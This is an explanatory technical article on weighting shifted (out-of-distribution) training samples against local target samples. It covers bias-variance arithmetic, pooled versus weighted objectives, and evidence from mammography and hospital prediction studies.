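# Weighting shifted training samples when they can be identified, and what fails when they cannot

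## What are shifted samples, and what does it mean to weight them?

Shifted samples are training data from a setting other than the one where people will use the model. When a training set mixes shifted and local samples, the developer can weight them by making errors on one group count more than errors on the other, so that a large shifted group does not dominate training over a small local one. To do this, the developer has to know which group each sample belongs to.

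Breast-cancer screening is a typical case. A public dataset from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, holds 5,997 mammography exams, of which only 149 are suspicious. A developer building a model for that programme therefore has few suspicious exams to train on, while collections from elsewhere hold thousands of abnormal cases. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added abnormal cases from two such collections to the local training data. One collection contained digitised film X-rays and the other digital scans from China. They tested every version of the model on the same local exams and measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random suspicious scan above a random normal one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.737 with local training data alone. It fell to 0.644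 with the Chinese scans, 0.640 with the film scans and 0.620 with both.

The design may exaggerate the harm. All the outside scans were abnormal, so a model could do well in training just by recognising which scans came from outside, and a classifier using the same image features separated the three collections almost perfectly. Other studies found more mixed results. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that in 43% of the settings they tried, adding a second hospital's chest X-rays lowered accuracy for the patient group the model did worst on. The extra data did this even though it resembled part of the test set, which included patients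 from both hospitals.

### Basic terms

A distribution here is a rule that fixes how often each combination of input and label occurs. The *target distribution* generates the cases on which people will judge the trained model, which in the example are the exams of the Newfoundland programme. Of the training samples, n come from the target distribution.

A *shifted sample* is a training sample from any distribution other than the target, and m is the number of them. The literature usually calls them out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. A shifted sample need not be faulty. The Chinese scans show real lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and for a clinic in China they might be target samples. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, call shifted samples surrogate data and list the common sources: public datasets, data the same organisation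 gathered in other circumstances, and synthetic data from a generative model.

A *loss* measures how badly a model's prediction for one sample misses that sample's label. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though training usually uses a smoother version. The *empirical risk* is the model's average loss on a set of training samples. The *target error* is the trained model's expected error on new samples from the target distribution. A developer wants a low target error but can compute only the empirical risk from the training set. The two may differ because the training set is small, or because part of it comes from the wrong distribution.

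### Bias and variance

These two sources of error are easiest to see when estimating an average. Suppose a hospital wants to know the average level of a substance in its patients' blood, in units that make the standard deviation among patients equal to 1. It measures 25 of its own patients. If it repeated this with many different sets of 25, the estimates would scatter around the true average. Their average squared distance from it, called the *variance* of the estimate, would be 1/25, or 0.04.

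Another hospital now offers 400 records, but the true average among its patients is 0.5 higher. An average of 400 records varies far less, with a variance of 1/400, or 0.0025, but its estimates centre on the wrong value. The distance between that value and the one the first hospital wants to estimate is the *bias*, here 0.5, and more records from the second hospital would never reduce it. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 0.2525 for the 400 outside records and 0.04 for the first hospital's own 25.

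The hospital could also throw all 425 records together and take one average. Jain and colleagues use this problem to show what happens then. With δ for the *shift size*, the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations, the expected squared error in one dimension is

(m / (n + m))² × δ² + 1 / (n + m)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With n = 25, m = 400 and δ = 0.5, they sum to about 0.224, more than five times the error from using the hospital's own sample alone. Adding only three outside records would have lowered the error slightly, to 0.039. The next section discusses why the error falls and then rises as the number of outside records grows.

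A classifier estimates a boundary between classes instead of an average, but the same two errors arise. In the simplest example in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023), the boundary is a single threshold halfway between the averages of two classes, so errors in those averages can misplace the threshold.

### Kinds of shift

Shifted samples can differ from target samples in several ways, and the difference matters for what weighting can achieve.

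- **A shift in inputs.** Some inputs become more common and others rarer, while any given input keeps the same label, or the same probability of each label. The usual name is covariate shift. Scans from film have a grain that digital scans lack, yet a tumour is a tumour in both.
- **A shift in the relation between input and label.** The same input deserves a different label in the two groups, or the same label with a different probability. This is concept shift. Two screening programmes with different standards for recalling a patient would label the same borderline scan differently.
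- **New classes.** The shifted samples show things that do not occur in the target task at all. In one experiment of De Silva and colleagues the target task was to tell birds from cats, and the shifted samples were pictures of ships and trucks under the same two label codes.

A fourth term, label shift, describes cases where how common each label is changes but the inputs that go with a given label stay the same. The mammography experiment partly fits this description, since the outside collections contributed only abnormal cases.

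*Covariate shift* has a fairly steady meaning, but the meaning of the other names varies between papers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats label shift and concept shift as separate categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) groups both under "semantic shifts" and illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts concept shift and semantic shift under one heading, which also includes new categories of object. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic shift" only for changes in the labels, especially new classes, and describes these changes as the focus of many detection tasks. The plain descriptions in the list above are safer than the names, because a method that detects "semantic shift" as one paper defines it may not detect what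 another paper calls by the same name.

Real shifts also tend to combine different kinds of change. The linear example of De Silva and colleagues changes both the inputs and their relation to the labels, although it looks like a pure shift in inputs. It moves the distributions of both classes along a line by the same distance, so the best threshold moves too. An input between the old and new thresholds therefore most probably belongs to the upper class in the target group and to the lower class in the shifted group.

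### Pooled training and the weighted objective

A developer who does not know, or does not care, which samples are shifted will normally minimise the average loss over all of them. This is *pooled training*. Its alternative, the *weighted objective*, averages the loss within each group first and then combines the two averages with a chosen weight α between 0 and 1. Write T for the average loss on the n target samples and S for the average loss on the m shifted samples. The two quantities to minimise are then

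pooled training: (n / (n + m)) × T + (m / (n + m)) × S

weighted objective: α × T + (1 − α) × S

The *target weight* α is the total weight of the target group in the objective. Pooled training is the case α = n/(n + m). At α = 1 the shifted samples have zero weight, so training is target-only.

In practice, a developer applies the weight by scaling each sample's loss. Relative to pooled training, the developer multiplies each target sample's loss by α divided by the target group's share of the data, and each shifted sample's loss by (1 − α) divided by the shifted group's share. With 100 target samples and 900 shifted ones, the multipliers are α/0.1 and (1 − α)/0.9.

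| Target weight α | Multiplier, each target sample | Multiplier, each shifted sample | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 | training on shifted samples only |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | pooled training |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 | equal totals for the two groups |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | target-only training |

In pooled training, each group's weight is its share of the samples. With 100 target samples, the target weight is 0.5 when there are 100 shifted samples, 0.1 when there are 900 and 0.01 when there are 9,900, even though nobody decided that the target group should matter less. The weighted objective lets a developer set the weight separately from the sample counts. As *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) explains, the number of shifted samples then controls how precisely their term is estimated, while the weight controls how much that term counts.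 The *oracle weight* is the value of α that gives the lowest target error. Developers can't compute it because they don't know both distributions, so they have to find a substitute.

### Where the weighted objective comes from

The idea developed in domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from a "source" domain with plenty of labelled data to a "target" domain with little. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) credits the combined objective to Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They reasoned that when target samples are few, minimising the error on those alone may not be best, because a small sample is noisy even though it comes from the right domain. They proved an upper limit on the target error for any fixed α, and tested the method on Amazon product reviews, using reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods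 to help classify clothing reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gave the fuller account that most later work cites. Its formula covers three older practices: source data alone (α = 0), target data alone (α = 1), and equal weight for every sample (pooled training). On product reviews, intermediate weights did better than all three. Unlike much of the work on covariate shift, the paper does not assume that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in both groups, though its guarantee is useful only if some single rule does well on both. Chen and Feng later analysed the same objective without assuming any relation between the two distributions.

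De Silva and colleagues came to the objective after finding that pooled error can fall and then rise as shifted samples accumulate. They used the older formula to show that a well-chosen weight removes the rise.

### A warning about notation

The meaning of α varies across these works, and De Silva and colleagues use it in two ways. They restate a theorem of Ben-David and colleagues in which α weights the average loss of each group, as above, but in the calculations for their linear example they apply it to the *sum* of the losses in each group. With sums, α = 1/2 weights every sample equally, so they equate it with pooled training. Their neural-network experiments follow the theorem, so α = 1/2 gives the two groups equal total weight, and they compare this remedy with pooled training.

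The conversion is simple. If a is the weight on sums, the target group's total weight is

α = a × n / (a × n + (1 − a) × m)

With 100 target and 900 shifted samples, a = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.1, and a = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.5. This difference explains why, in the linear example with no shift, the best a is 1/2 for any number of OOD samples. On the scale of group totals, that weight is α = n/(n + m), which weights every sample equally, as it should when they all come from the same distribution.

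Jain and colleagues also average within groups, but they use α for the weight of the surrogate group, so their α is 1 minus the target weight. Blitzer and colleagues, Ben-David and colleagues, and Chen and Feng all use α for the weight on the target group's average. Chen and Feng call α = 1/2 "equal-domain weighting" and α = n/(n + m) "proportional pooling". From here on, α means the total weight of the target group, and numbers from other conventions are converted to match.

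### Two conditions

De Silva and colleagues state two conditions that their solution needs:

1. The developer must know which training samples are shifted.
2. The developer must have held-out target samples with which to tune α.

To write down the weighted objective, the developer must know which group each sample belongs to, because T and S are averages over groups. The developer also needs held-out target samples to choose α, because the training loss is no guide. Putting all the weight on whichever group is easier to fit would give a low training loss but perhaps a useless model. The developer instead trains with several values of α and keeps the one with the lowest error on the held-out samples.

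In the mammography case, the first condition is easy to meet because every scan is labeled with its collection. The second is harder. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues set aside 10% of the local patients for validation, which gives roughly 15 suspicious cases if the split is even. That is little evidence for choosing one weight over another. Many training sets have no record of where each sample came from. Samples held out from such a set may include shifted ones too, so even tuning α requires a *clean reference sample*, a usually small set of samples that certainly come from the target distribution.

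De Silva and colleagues call the setting in which the shifted samples are known "idealistic" and the practical utility of their result "limited". They assembled their datasets from parts whose origin they knew, so they could weight the shifted samples without having to detect them. They left detection to future research.

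## Why do shifted samples first help and then harm when they are pooled?

As the blood-test example showed, pooling shifted samples lowers an estimate's variance but adds bias. Target error may therefore fall and then rise as more shifted samples are added, even though they all come from the same source. De Silva and colleagues demonstrate this reversal with a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand.

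### A classifier with one threshold

The classifier sorts cases into two equally common classes using a single number. In the target distribution, that number follows a bell curve centred on −5 for one class and +5 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 10. The shifted distribution has the same two curves, both moved 1.6 to the right. In standard deviations, the target classes centre on −0.5 and 0.5, and the shift size δ is 0.16. The best threshold for the target distribution is 0, which still misclassifies 30.85% of target cases because the classes overlap so much.

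The learner estimates the best threshold by averaging the training samples of each class and taking the midpoint of the two averages. In pooled training, a share m/(n + m) of each class comes from the shifted distribution, so each class average is too far right by δm/(n + m) in expectation. The midpoint shifts by the same amount, so the threshold has a bias of δm/(n + m).

The threshold also varies from one training set to another. Each class has (n + m)/2 samples, so each class average has a variance of 2/(n + m). The midpoint is half the sum of two independent averages, and its variance is a quarter of the sum of theirs, or 1/(n + m). The expected squared distance between the learned threshold and the best one is therefore

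1 / (n + m) + (δm / (n + m))²

This is the formula that gave the error of the hospital's pooled blood average. With n = 100 target samples and δ = 0.16, it gives these values:

| Shifted samples m | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error of threshold | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01000 | 0 | 0.01000 | 30.94% |
| 24 | 0.00806 | 0.00096 | 0.00902 | 30.93% |
| 64 | 0.00610 | 0.00390 | 0.01000 | 30.94% |
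| 200 | 0.00333 | 0.01138 | 0.01471 | 30.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.02116 | 0.02207 | 31.05% |
| without limit | 0 | 0.02560 | 0.02560 | 31.08% |

The dip occurs because the variance starts falling immediately, while the squared bias starts from zero and at first grows with the square of m. The first few shifted samples therefore add almost no bias. Later ones add more bias and have less variance left to remove.

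The formula gives the lowest squared error at m = n/(2nδ² − 1), which is about 24 here. De Silva and colleagues put the minimum at 28 in a figure caption. The difference hardly matters, because any m from 16 to 34 gives a squared error within 1% of the minimum.

Misplacing the threshold slightly adds little classification error. Near the best threshold the two classes are about equally likely, so the extra mistakes in one class nearly cancel the mistakes avoided in the other. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the best threshold. With these class centres, the extra target error is about 0.088 times the mean squared error of the threshold. Compared with training on the target samples alone, pooling at its best avoids about one mistake in 12,000 cases, while pooling unlimited shifted samples adds about one in 730. The range from best to worst is about 0.15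 percentage points. The curves on the De Silva and colleagues slides look steep because the plot's vertical axis runs only from 30.88% to 31.00%. The example proves that pooling can first help and then harm, but the effect is tiny.

### When pooling becomes harmful

Whether shifted samples first help and then harm depends on nδ². This is the ratio of the squared shift, δ², to 1/n, the variance that the threshold would have with target samples alone.

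| Value of nδ² | Threshold error as shifted samples accumulate | Shift size if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | falls throughout | up to 0.071 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | falls, then rises, but stays below the target-only error | 0.071 to 0.1 |
| above 1 | falls, then rises above the target-only error | above 0.1 |

In the running example, nδ² = 2.56, so pooling eventually does harm. The harm begins once m passes n/(nδ² − 1), which is 64 here. At its lowest point, the squared error is below the target-only error by a fraction 1/(4nδ²), or just under 10%. If δ is much above 1, even a single shifted sample raises the expected error.

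A plot can miss the reversal if it stops too early. De Silva and colleagues draw their curves up to m = 200. The curve for a shift of 0.08 standard deviations falls over that whole range, but the formula puts its turning point at m = 357.

The number of target samples matters as much as the shift. At δ = 0.16, a developer with 19 target samples would gain from every shifted sample added, and one with 39 would never end up worse off than with target samples alone. With 500 target samples, pooling can reduce squared error by at most 2%, and it does worse than the target samples alone from the 43rd shifted sample onward. The shift is the same in all these cases, but a developer with more target samples has less variance to remove.

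Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, derived the same rule for a much wider class of models. They consider a model fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. They measure error by how far the learned distribution lies from the target distribution. For a model with one parameter, this error is approximately

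½ × [1 / (n + m) + (m / (n + m))² × t]

Here t is the squared difference between the target and shifted parameters, multiplied by the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. When the parameter is the average of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, t equals δ². If nt is at most 0.5, using all the shifted samples is best. Otherwise the best number is n/(2nt − 1), or all of them if fewer are available. The derivation assumes large samples and a small shift. For models with many parameters, t becomes an average over them.

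Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this rule and tested it on pictures of the same objects in different styles, with ten labelled target pictures per class. On the DomainNet dataset, average accuracy was 16.7% with target pictures only, 54.3% with every picture from the other styles added, and 55.8% with the amounts their method chose. On a smaller dataset, Office-Home, the figures were 45.2%, 77.2% and 78.2%. Adding every picture thus raised accuracy by 32 to 38 points, and the surplus samples lowered it by only 1 to 1.5 points.

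How many shifted samples to use also depends on a good estimate of t, and the method re-estimates t throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues set the amounts only once, accuracy on Office-Home was between 68.7% and 77.2%, at best equal to using all the samples. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the developer can weight the shifted samples, using all of them is optimal.

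The older theory of domain adaptation does not predict the dip in target error. De Silva and colleagues applied Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound on target error to the running example, with the target weight set to n/(n + m). The bound was too high to rule out any error rate, and it did not fall and rise where the true error did. Its shape matched the true error curve somewhat better when the shift was large.

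### Experiments with neural networks

De Silva and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. In each experiment, they kept a small set of target images fixed, added more and more shifted ones, and trained a network on the pooled set. They tested it only on target images and usually averaged ten runs. *SmallConv* is a small convolutional network with 0.12 million parameters. The two wide residual networks are WRN-10-2, with 10 layers, and the larger WRN-16-4, with 16.

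| Target task | n | Shifted samples | Network | Target error as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat (CIFAR-10) | 100 | the same classes, rotated | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | falls for small rotations, reverses for large ones |
| Frog or horse (CIFAR-10) | 100 | the same classes, blurred | WRN-10-2 | falls for light blur, reverses for heavy blur |
| One of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | 100 | another of the five pairs | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | reverses in the three highlighted cases out of 20 |
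| Ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | rotated digits | SmallConv | reverses for larger rotations |
| Photos of dogs, elephants and horses (PACS) | 30 | art, cartoons or sketches | WRN-16-4 | reverses with sketches |
| Photos of birds and planes (DomainNet) | 50 | the same objects in other styles | WRN-16-4 | reverses in some styles |
| Ten classes of CIFAR-10 | 100 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | WRN-10-2 | falls throughout |

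The last row comes from CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken pictures from ImageNet. The ImageNet pictures helped less than the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have, so there was a shift, but adding more of them never raised the error. In the running example's terms, this looks like a case where nδ² is small.

As shifted images are added, the error can fall and then rise again without exceeding the error from target images alone. For WRN-10-2, with images rotated by 60° or 135°, the error was higher at 20 rotated images per target image than at lower ratios. For SmallConv at 135°, the error at 50 rotated images per target image was higher even than with no rotated images.

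The effects here are differences of percentage points, much larger than the hundredths of a point in the threshold example. In the slides by De Silva and colleagues, errors range from roughly 8% to 20% for the rotated digits and from 12% to 28% for the birds and planes. Part of that spread comes from a comparison curve that adds more target images, so the full range overstates the harm.

Many of the networks performed poorly. The plotted errors for the three animals in PACS lie between 48% and 60%, compared with 67% for guessing. In a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal and five target photos of each, two of the three other styles produced a reversal. The error there was around 85%, compared with 97.5% for guessing, and the result comes from only three runs. Target samples were very scarce in these experiments, which is also when shifted samples have the most variance to remove.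 The three highlighted pairs show that the reversal can occur in two different networks, but not how common it is.

Larger target sets changed the pattern as the formula would suggest. De Silva and colleagues varied both n and m for the threshold example, for digits rotated by 30° and for the 40 kinds of animal. The dip in error was clear when n was small. As n grew, the dip became shallower or vanished, and in some cases the error rose from the start. They argue that a dip could still occur with many target samples if the task is hard enough to need even more. They found one at n = 500 in a version of the threshold example with wider, more overlapping classes.

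### Common remedies that did not stop the rise

De Silva and colleagues tested whether three good training practices limit the damage from shifted samples when a developer does not know which ones they are. They used WRN-10-2, with 100 pictures of birds and cats as target samples and pictures of ships and trucks as shifted ones.

- **Data augmentation.** They trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures.
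- **Pre-training.** They first trained the network on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats. They then fine-tuned it on the pooled set, adjusting only the last layer for 50 epochs and the whole network for another 50.
- **Hyperparameter search.** For each number of shifted samples, they searched for the best training settings, judging each by its error on held-out target samples.

Augmentation and pre-training lowered the error overall. With all three practices, the error still rose as the number of ship and truck samples grew, even though the search had a clean reference sample, which the developer would lack.

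This test used only one pair of tasks, and the pair was extreme because training on ships and trucks does little to help a network tell birds from cats. The pre-training result also applies only to fine-tuning on the contaminated set. A developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning on target samples alone, but would need to know which samples those are.

### Evidence from hospitals

Medical records offer a more realistic test because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and how they record data. The studies mostly vary which hospitals join the training set or how many local records it contains. They rarely vary the number of outside records, so they are better evidence about when outside data help than about the shape of the curve.

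In several studies, the amount of local data matters. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared models for a German university hospital with and without data from an American hospital. The models predicted death, length of stay and readmission in intensive care. Outside data could help when there was little or no local data, but purely local models generally did better once there was enough local data.

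Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, studied 122,251 intensive-care stays in three American health systems. They averaged the AUC over 12 predictions, such as death and the need for a ventilator. The smallest system, in Chicago, had 22,000 stays, so pooling added more than four outside records for each local one. With a standard method based on decision trees, pooling lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.784 in Chicago and from 0.800 to 0.797 at the Boston hospital, but raised it from 0.793 to 0.804 at the third system. With a neural network trained on sequences of hospital events, pooling raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.009 at each site. Most of these changes are smaller than the margins of error. When Burkhart and colleagues reduced the local training data, models trained on several sites did clearly better than local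 models, but the local models largely caught up after about 3,000 examples.

Studies of other hospital networks found no harm from pooling. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on data from two Dutch hospitals matched each hospital's own model, with AUCs of 0.709 and 0.740. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, a study of predicting acute kidney injury, a model trained only on local records was not the best choice for any of the 23 hospitals. Five had too few cases to train a local model. Compared with a federated model, which combines training from each hospital without moving its records, local models generally did better only in the largest hospitals, and by small margins.

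*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven raised the AUC by about 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. A model trained on the academic hospitals worked in the community hospitals, but one trained on the community hospitals did not work in the academic ones. A single shift size δ cannot describe this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

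How much the outside hospital differs also matters. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its confidence as a measure of the distance between the hospitals. This distance correlated modestly (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, while differences in patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly. At one hospital, a model trained only on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals by this measure raised the AUC to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Each hospital contributed the same number of training records, so the difference came from the kind of data, not the amount. The result also depended on the model. At another hospital, adding data from even the three furthest hospitals slightly improved a recurrent neural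 network.

The chest X-ray results of Compton and colleagues have a different cause. Disease rates differed between the hospitals, so a model trained on the pooled set can use the source of an image as a shortcut to its label, as in the mammography experiment. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. A shortage of samples can hardly explain the results, because each of the four datasets held between 100,000 and 243,000 images.

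This shortcut misclassifies healthy patients from the hospital with more disease and sick patients from the hospital with less. Compton and colleagues found 47 settings in which adding a hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. In 37 of them, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others. When they cut each pooled set to the size of the original one, accuracy for the worst-served group fell in 51% of settings, up from 43%.

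## How can the right weight make error fall as shifted samples are added?

Pooled training can do harm because each extra shifted sample raises the shifted group's share of the total weight. The weighted objective lets the developer fix that share in advance, so extra shifted samples only make the group's average more precise.

### The running example with weights

In the threshold example, the learner can compute one threshold from the n target samples and another from the m shifted ones, then combine them with weights α and 1 − α. For an estimate built from averages, this is the same as minimising the weighted objective. The target samples' threshold is correct on average and has a variance of 1/n. The shifted samples' threshold has a variance of 1/m and lies too far right by δ. In the combination, the bias is (1 − α)δ and each variance counts with the square of its weight. The expected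 squared error is therefore

α² / n + (1 − α)² × (1/m + δ²)

Setting α to n/(n + m) gives the formula for pooled training. If α is held constant, m appears only in a term proportional to 1/m, so the error falls with every added shifted sample, though it may still be high. With n = 100 and δ = 0.16, weighting the two groups equally (α = 0.5) gives an error of 0.0089 + 0.25/m. With 24 shifted samples, the error is 0.0193, almost twice the 0.0100 from target samples alone. Equal weighting needs at least 228 shifted samples to do better than target-only training.

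The oracle weight is the value of α at which the derivative of the error is zero:

α / n = (1 − α) × (1/m + δ²)

Writing k for m/(1 + mδ²), the solution is α = n/(n + k), and the squared error at that weight is

1 / (n + k) = 1 / (n + m/(1 + mδ²))

A learner with n + k target samples and no shifted ones would have the same error, so adding the m shifted samples reduces error as much as adding k target samples.

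| Shifted samples m | Squared error, pooled | Oracle weight α | Squared error, oracle weight | Worth in target samples (k) | Weight of a target sample relative to a shifted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | |
| 24 | 0.0090 | 0.87 | 0.0087 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | 0.0080 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.0147 | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 32.7 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0221 | 0.73 | 0.0073 | 37.6 | 26.6 |
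| without limit | 0.0256 | 0.72 | 0.0072 | 39.1 | without limit |

Pooling has no benefit left at 64 shifted samples, while the error at the oracle weight keeps falling. Even with unlimited shifted samples, though, the oracle weight avoids only about one classification mistake per 4,000 cases compared with target-only training.

The last column of the table follows from the rule that each target sample should count 1 + mδ² times as much as a shifted one. This ratio does not depend on the number of target samples, but it grows with m because all the shifted samples share the same bias. Adding more of them averages out their individual noise but does not reduce the bias, so each one should get less weight.

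De Silva and colleagues plot an optimal weight that rises with m, whereas the oracle weight in the table falls. Both weights give the same solution, but De Silva and colleagues apply theirs to the sums of the losses, where the optimum is (1 + mδ²)/(2 + mδ²), or 0.62 for 24 shifted samples and 0.96 for 1,000. They found this optimum numerically, by minimising the classification error instead of the squared error of the threshold. They also simulated a version with only four target samples, and the error at the best weight fell steadily as shifted samples were added, in agreement with their formula.

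For the hospital with 25 patients of its own and 400 outside records, the oracle weight on its own sample is 0.86. This gives a squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.04 from the hospital's own sample alone and 0.224 from pooling. The 400 outside records reduce error about as much as four more local records would.

### Why an unlimited supply is worth only 1/δ²

As m grows, k approaches a maximum of 1/δ², which is about 39 target samples in the running example. Halving the shift to 0.08 raises the maximum to 156, while a shift of one standard deviation lowers it to 1. The first 1/δ² shifted samples provide half of that maximum, so in the running example the first 39 are worth almost 20 target samples, and all later ones together add only about 20 more.

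Shifted samples can reduce squared error by at most a fraction 1/(1 + nδ²), which shrinks as the number of target samples, n, grows. At δ = 0.16, the largest possible reduction is 80% with 10 target samples, 28% with 100, and less than 4% with 1,000.

This limit applies to weighting. Someone who knew that every shifted sample lay exactly 1.6 units too far right could avoid it by subtracting 1.6 from each and pooling them all without bias. The oracle weight uses only the size of the shift, not its direction.

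Chen and Feng found a similar ceiling for methods of every kind when the learner does not know the exact relation between the groups. They studied classification problems in which the boundary of the shifted group may tilt away from the target boundary by up to τ. They write s for the strength of the part of the shifted group's signal that points in the target's direction. Up to a constant factor, the lowest worst-case excess error that any method can achieve is

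1 / (n + s² / (1/m + τ²))

With s = 1 and τ = δ, this equals 1/(n + k). Even unlimited shifted samples contribute at most s²/τ². With the shifted distribution fully known, several target boundaries remain compatible with it, and target samples are needed to distinguish them.

### Three claims of different strength

De Silva and colleagues conclude from the threshold example that weighting removes the rise in error and always improves on training without shifted samples. This conclusion combines three claims, some of which hold more widely than others.

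**The oracle weight is never worse than target-only training or pooling.** This is true for any model, loss and shift, because the oracle can choose α = 1, which is target-only training, or the value of α that gives pooling. The argument does not show that the oracle weight improves on either, and it does not cover a weight estimated from data.

**Error does not always fall steadily as shifted samples are added.** It does in the threshold example, where k always grows with m, but in general an extra sample can raise error even when there is no shift. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved this in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* for linear models without an intercept that minimise squared, absolute or hinge loss. However large the training set, there is some distribution for which one more sample raises the expected loss. This contradicts the opening claim of De Silva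 and colleagues' later paper that more target data always improves a model.

One of their examples has only two possible samples, with inputs 1 and 0.1 and a correct output of 1 for both. The model multiplies the input by a slope, so a slope of 1 fits the first sample and a slope of 10 fits the second. The first sample is extremely rare. A training set without it gives a slope of 10, which is almost ideal. A training set of ten that contains it once gives a slope of about 1.7, which is bad for nearly every new case. A larger training set dilutes the rare sample but is also more likely to contain it. If the sample is rare enough, the growing chance of containing it outweighs the dilution, and the expected loss keeps rising, until the training set has about 99 samples.

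This example also refutes the general claim about weighting. Suppose a developer has no target samples, and the supposedly shifted samples come from the target distribution. The oracle then has no weight to choose, and the error can rise as samples are added.

Researchers have proved that error falls steadily with more data for only a few learners. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) names two, one that estimates an average by maximum likelihood and one that memorises the training labels and gives a default answer for any unfamiliar input. The threshold example behaves well because its learner works with averages. Loog and colleagues proved that estimates of a bell curve's variance can get worse with more data, even when its average is known.

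A weaker form of the claim holds in general if the oracle may also discard shifted samples. With m + 1 of them, it can drop one at random and then do whatever was best with m. The lowest achievable error therefore never rises, though it may stay the same.

With the right weight, adding shifted samples strictly lowers the error at any distance. In the threshold example, this holds even for a very large shift because k is always above zero. Near α = 1, moving a small weight u from the target group to the shifted group lowers the target group's contribution to the variance by about 2u/n and adds u² × (1/m + δ²) to the error. When u is small enough, the reduction is always larger than the added error. With 100 target samples and an unlimited supply of shifted ones, moving 1% of the weight removes 0.000199 and adds 0.0000026.

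The gain from adding shifted samples may be negligible. At a shift of two standard deviations, an unlimited supply of them lowers the squared error by 0.25%, as much as a quarter of a target sample would.

This argument requires the target-only estimate to be correct on average. Many models are deliberately biased, for example by a penalty that keeps their parameters small. A small weight on the shifted group then changes the existing bias in either direction, by an amount proportional to u. In other problems the shifted samples cannot help, because the target samples already determine the best classifier. In Chen and Feng's formula, a shifted group with no signal in the target's direction has s = 0, so it contributes nothing however many samples it has.

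### Several dimensions and Stein's paradox

Jain and colleagues derived the gain at any distance for averages in several dimensions. Suppose the hospital measures d different substances in each patient's blood, all independent and with a standard deviation of 1. Let R be the squared distance between the two hospitals' true averages, added up over the substances. Written with the target weight α, the expected total squared error is

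(1 − α)² × R + (α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) × d

and its lowest value is

(d / n) × (R + d/m) / (R + d/m + d/n)

The factor d/n is the error from target samples alone. The fraction after it is below 1 for any R, so the oracle weight always reduces the error. Rearranging the expression gives d/(n + m/(1 + mR/d)). This is the one-dimensional result with R/d, the average squared shift per substance, in place of δ².

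The oracle weight lowers the total error, but it can raise the error for an individual substance. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients of its own and unlimited outside records, which are shifted by 0.16 in only one of ten substances. The oracle weight lowers the total squared error from 0.100 to 0.020 but raises the squared error for the shifted substance from 0.010 to 0.017.

Jain and colleagues connect the result to *Stein's paradox*. The obvious way to estimate three or more averages at once is to use the sample averages. The statistician Charles Stein showed that moving the sample averages towards an arbitrary fixed point, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error whatever the true averages are. This seems paradoxical because the point need not be related to the averages being estimated.

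Weighted training pulls the estimate toward the average of the shifted samples. This adds bias but reduces random scatter, and with a suitable weight the reduction outweighs the bias. In three or more dimensions, a weight chosen from the data can reliably do better than target-only training. The threshold example has only one dimension, so a gain is guaranteed only if the weight is set by an oracle that knows the size of the shift.

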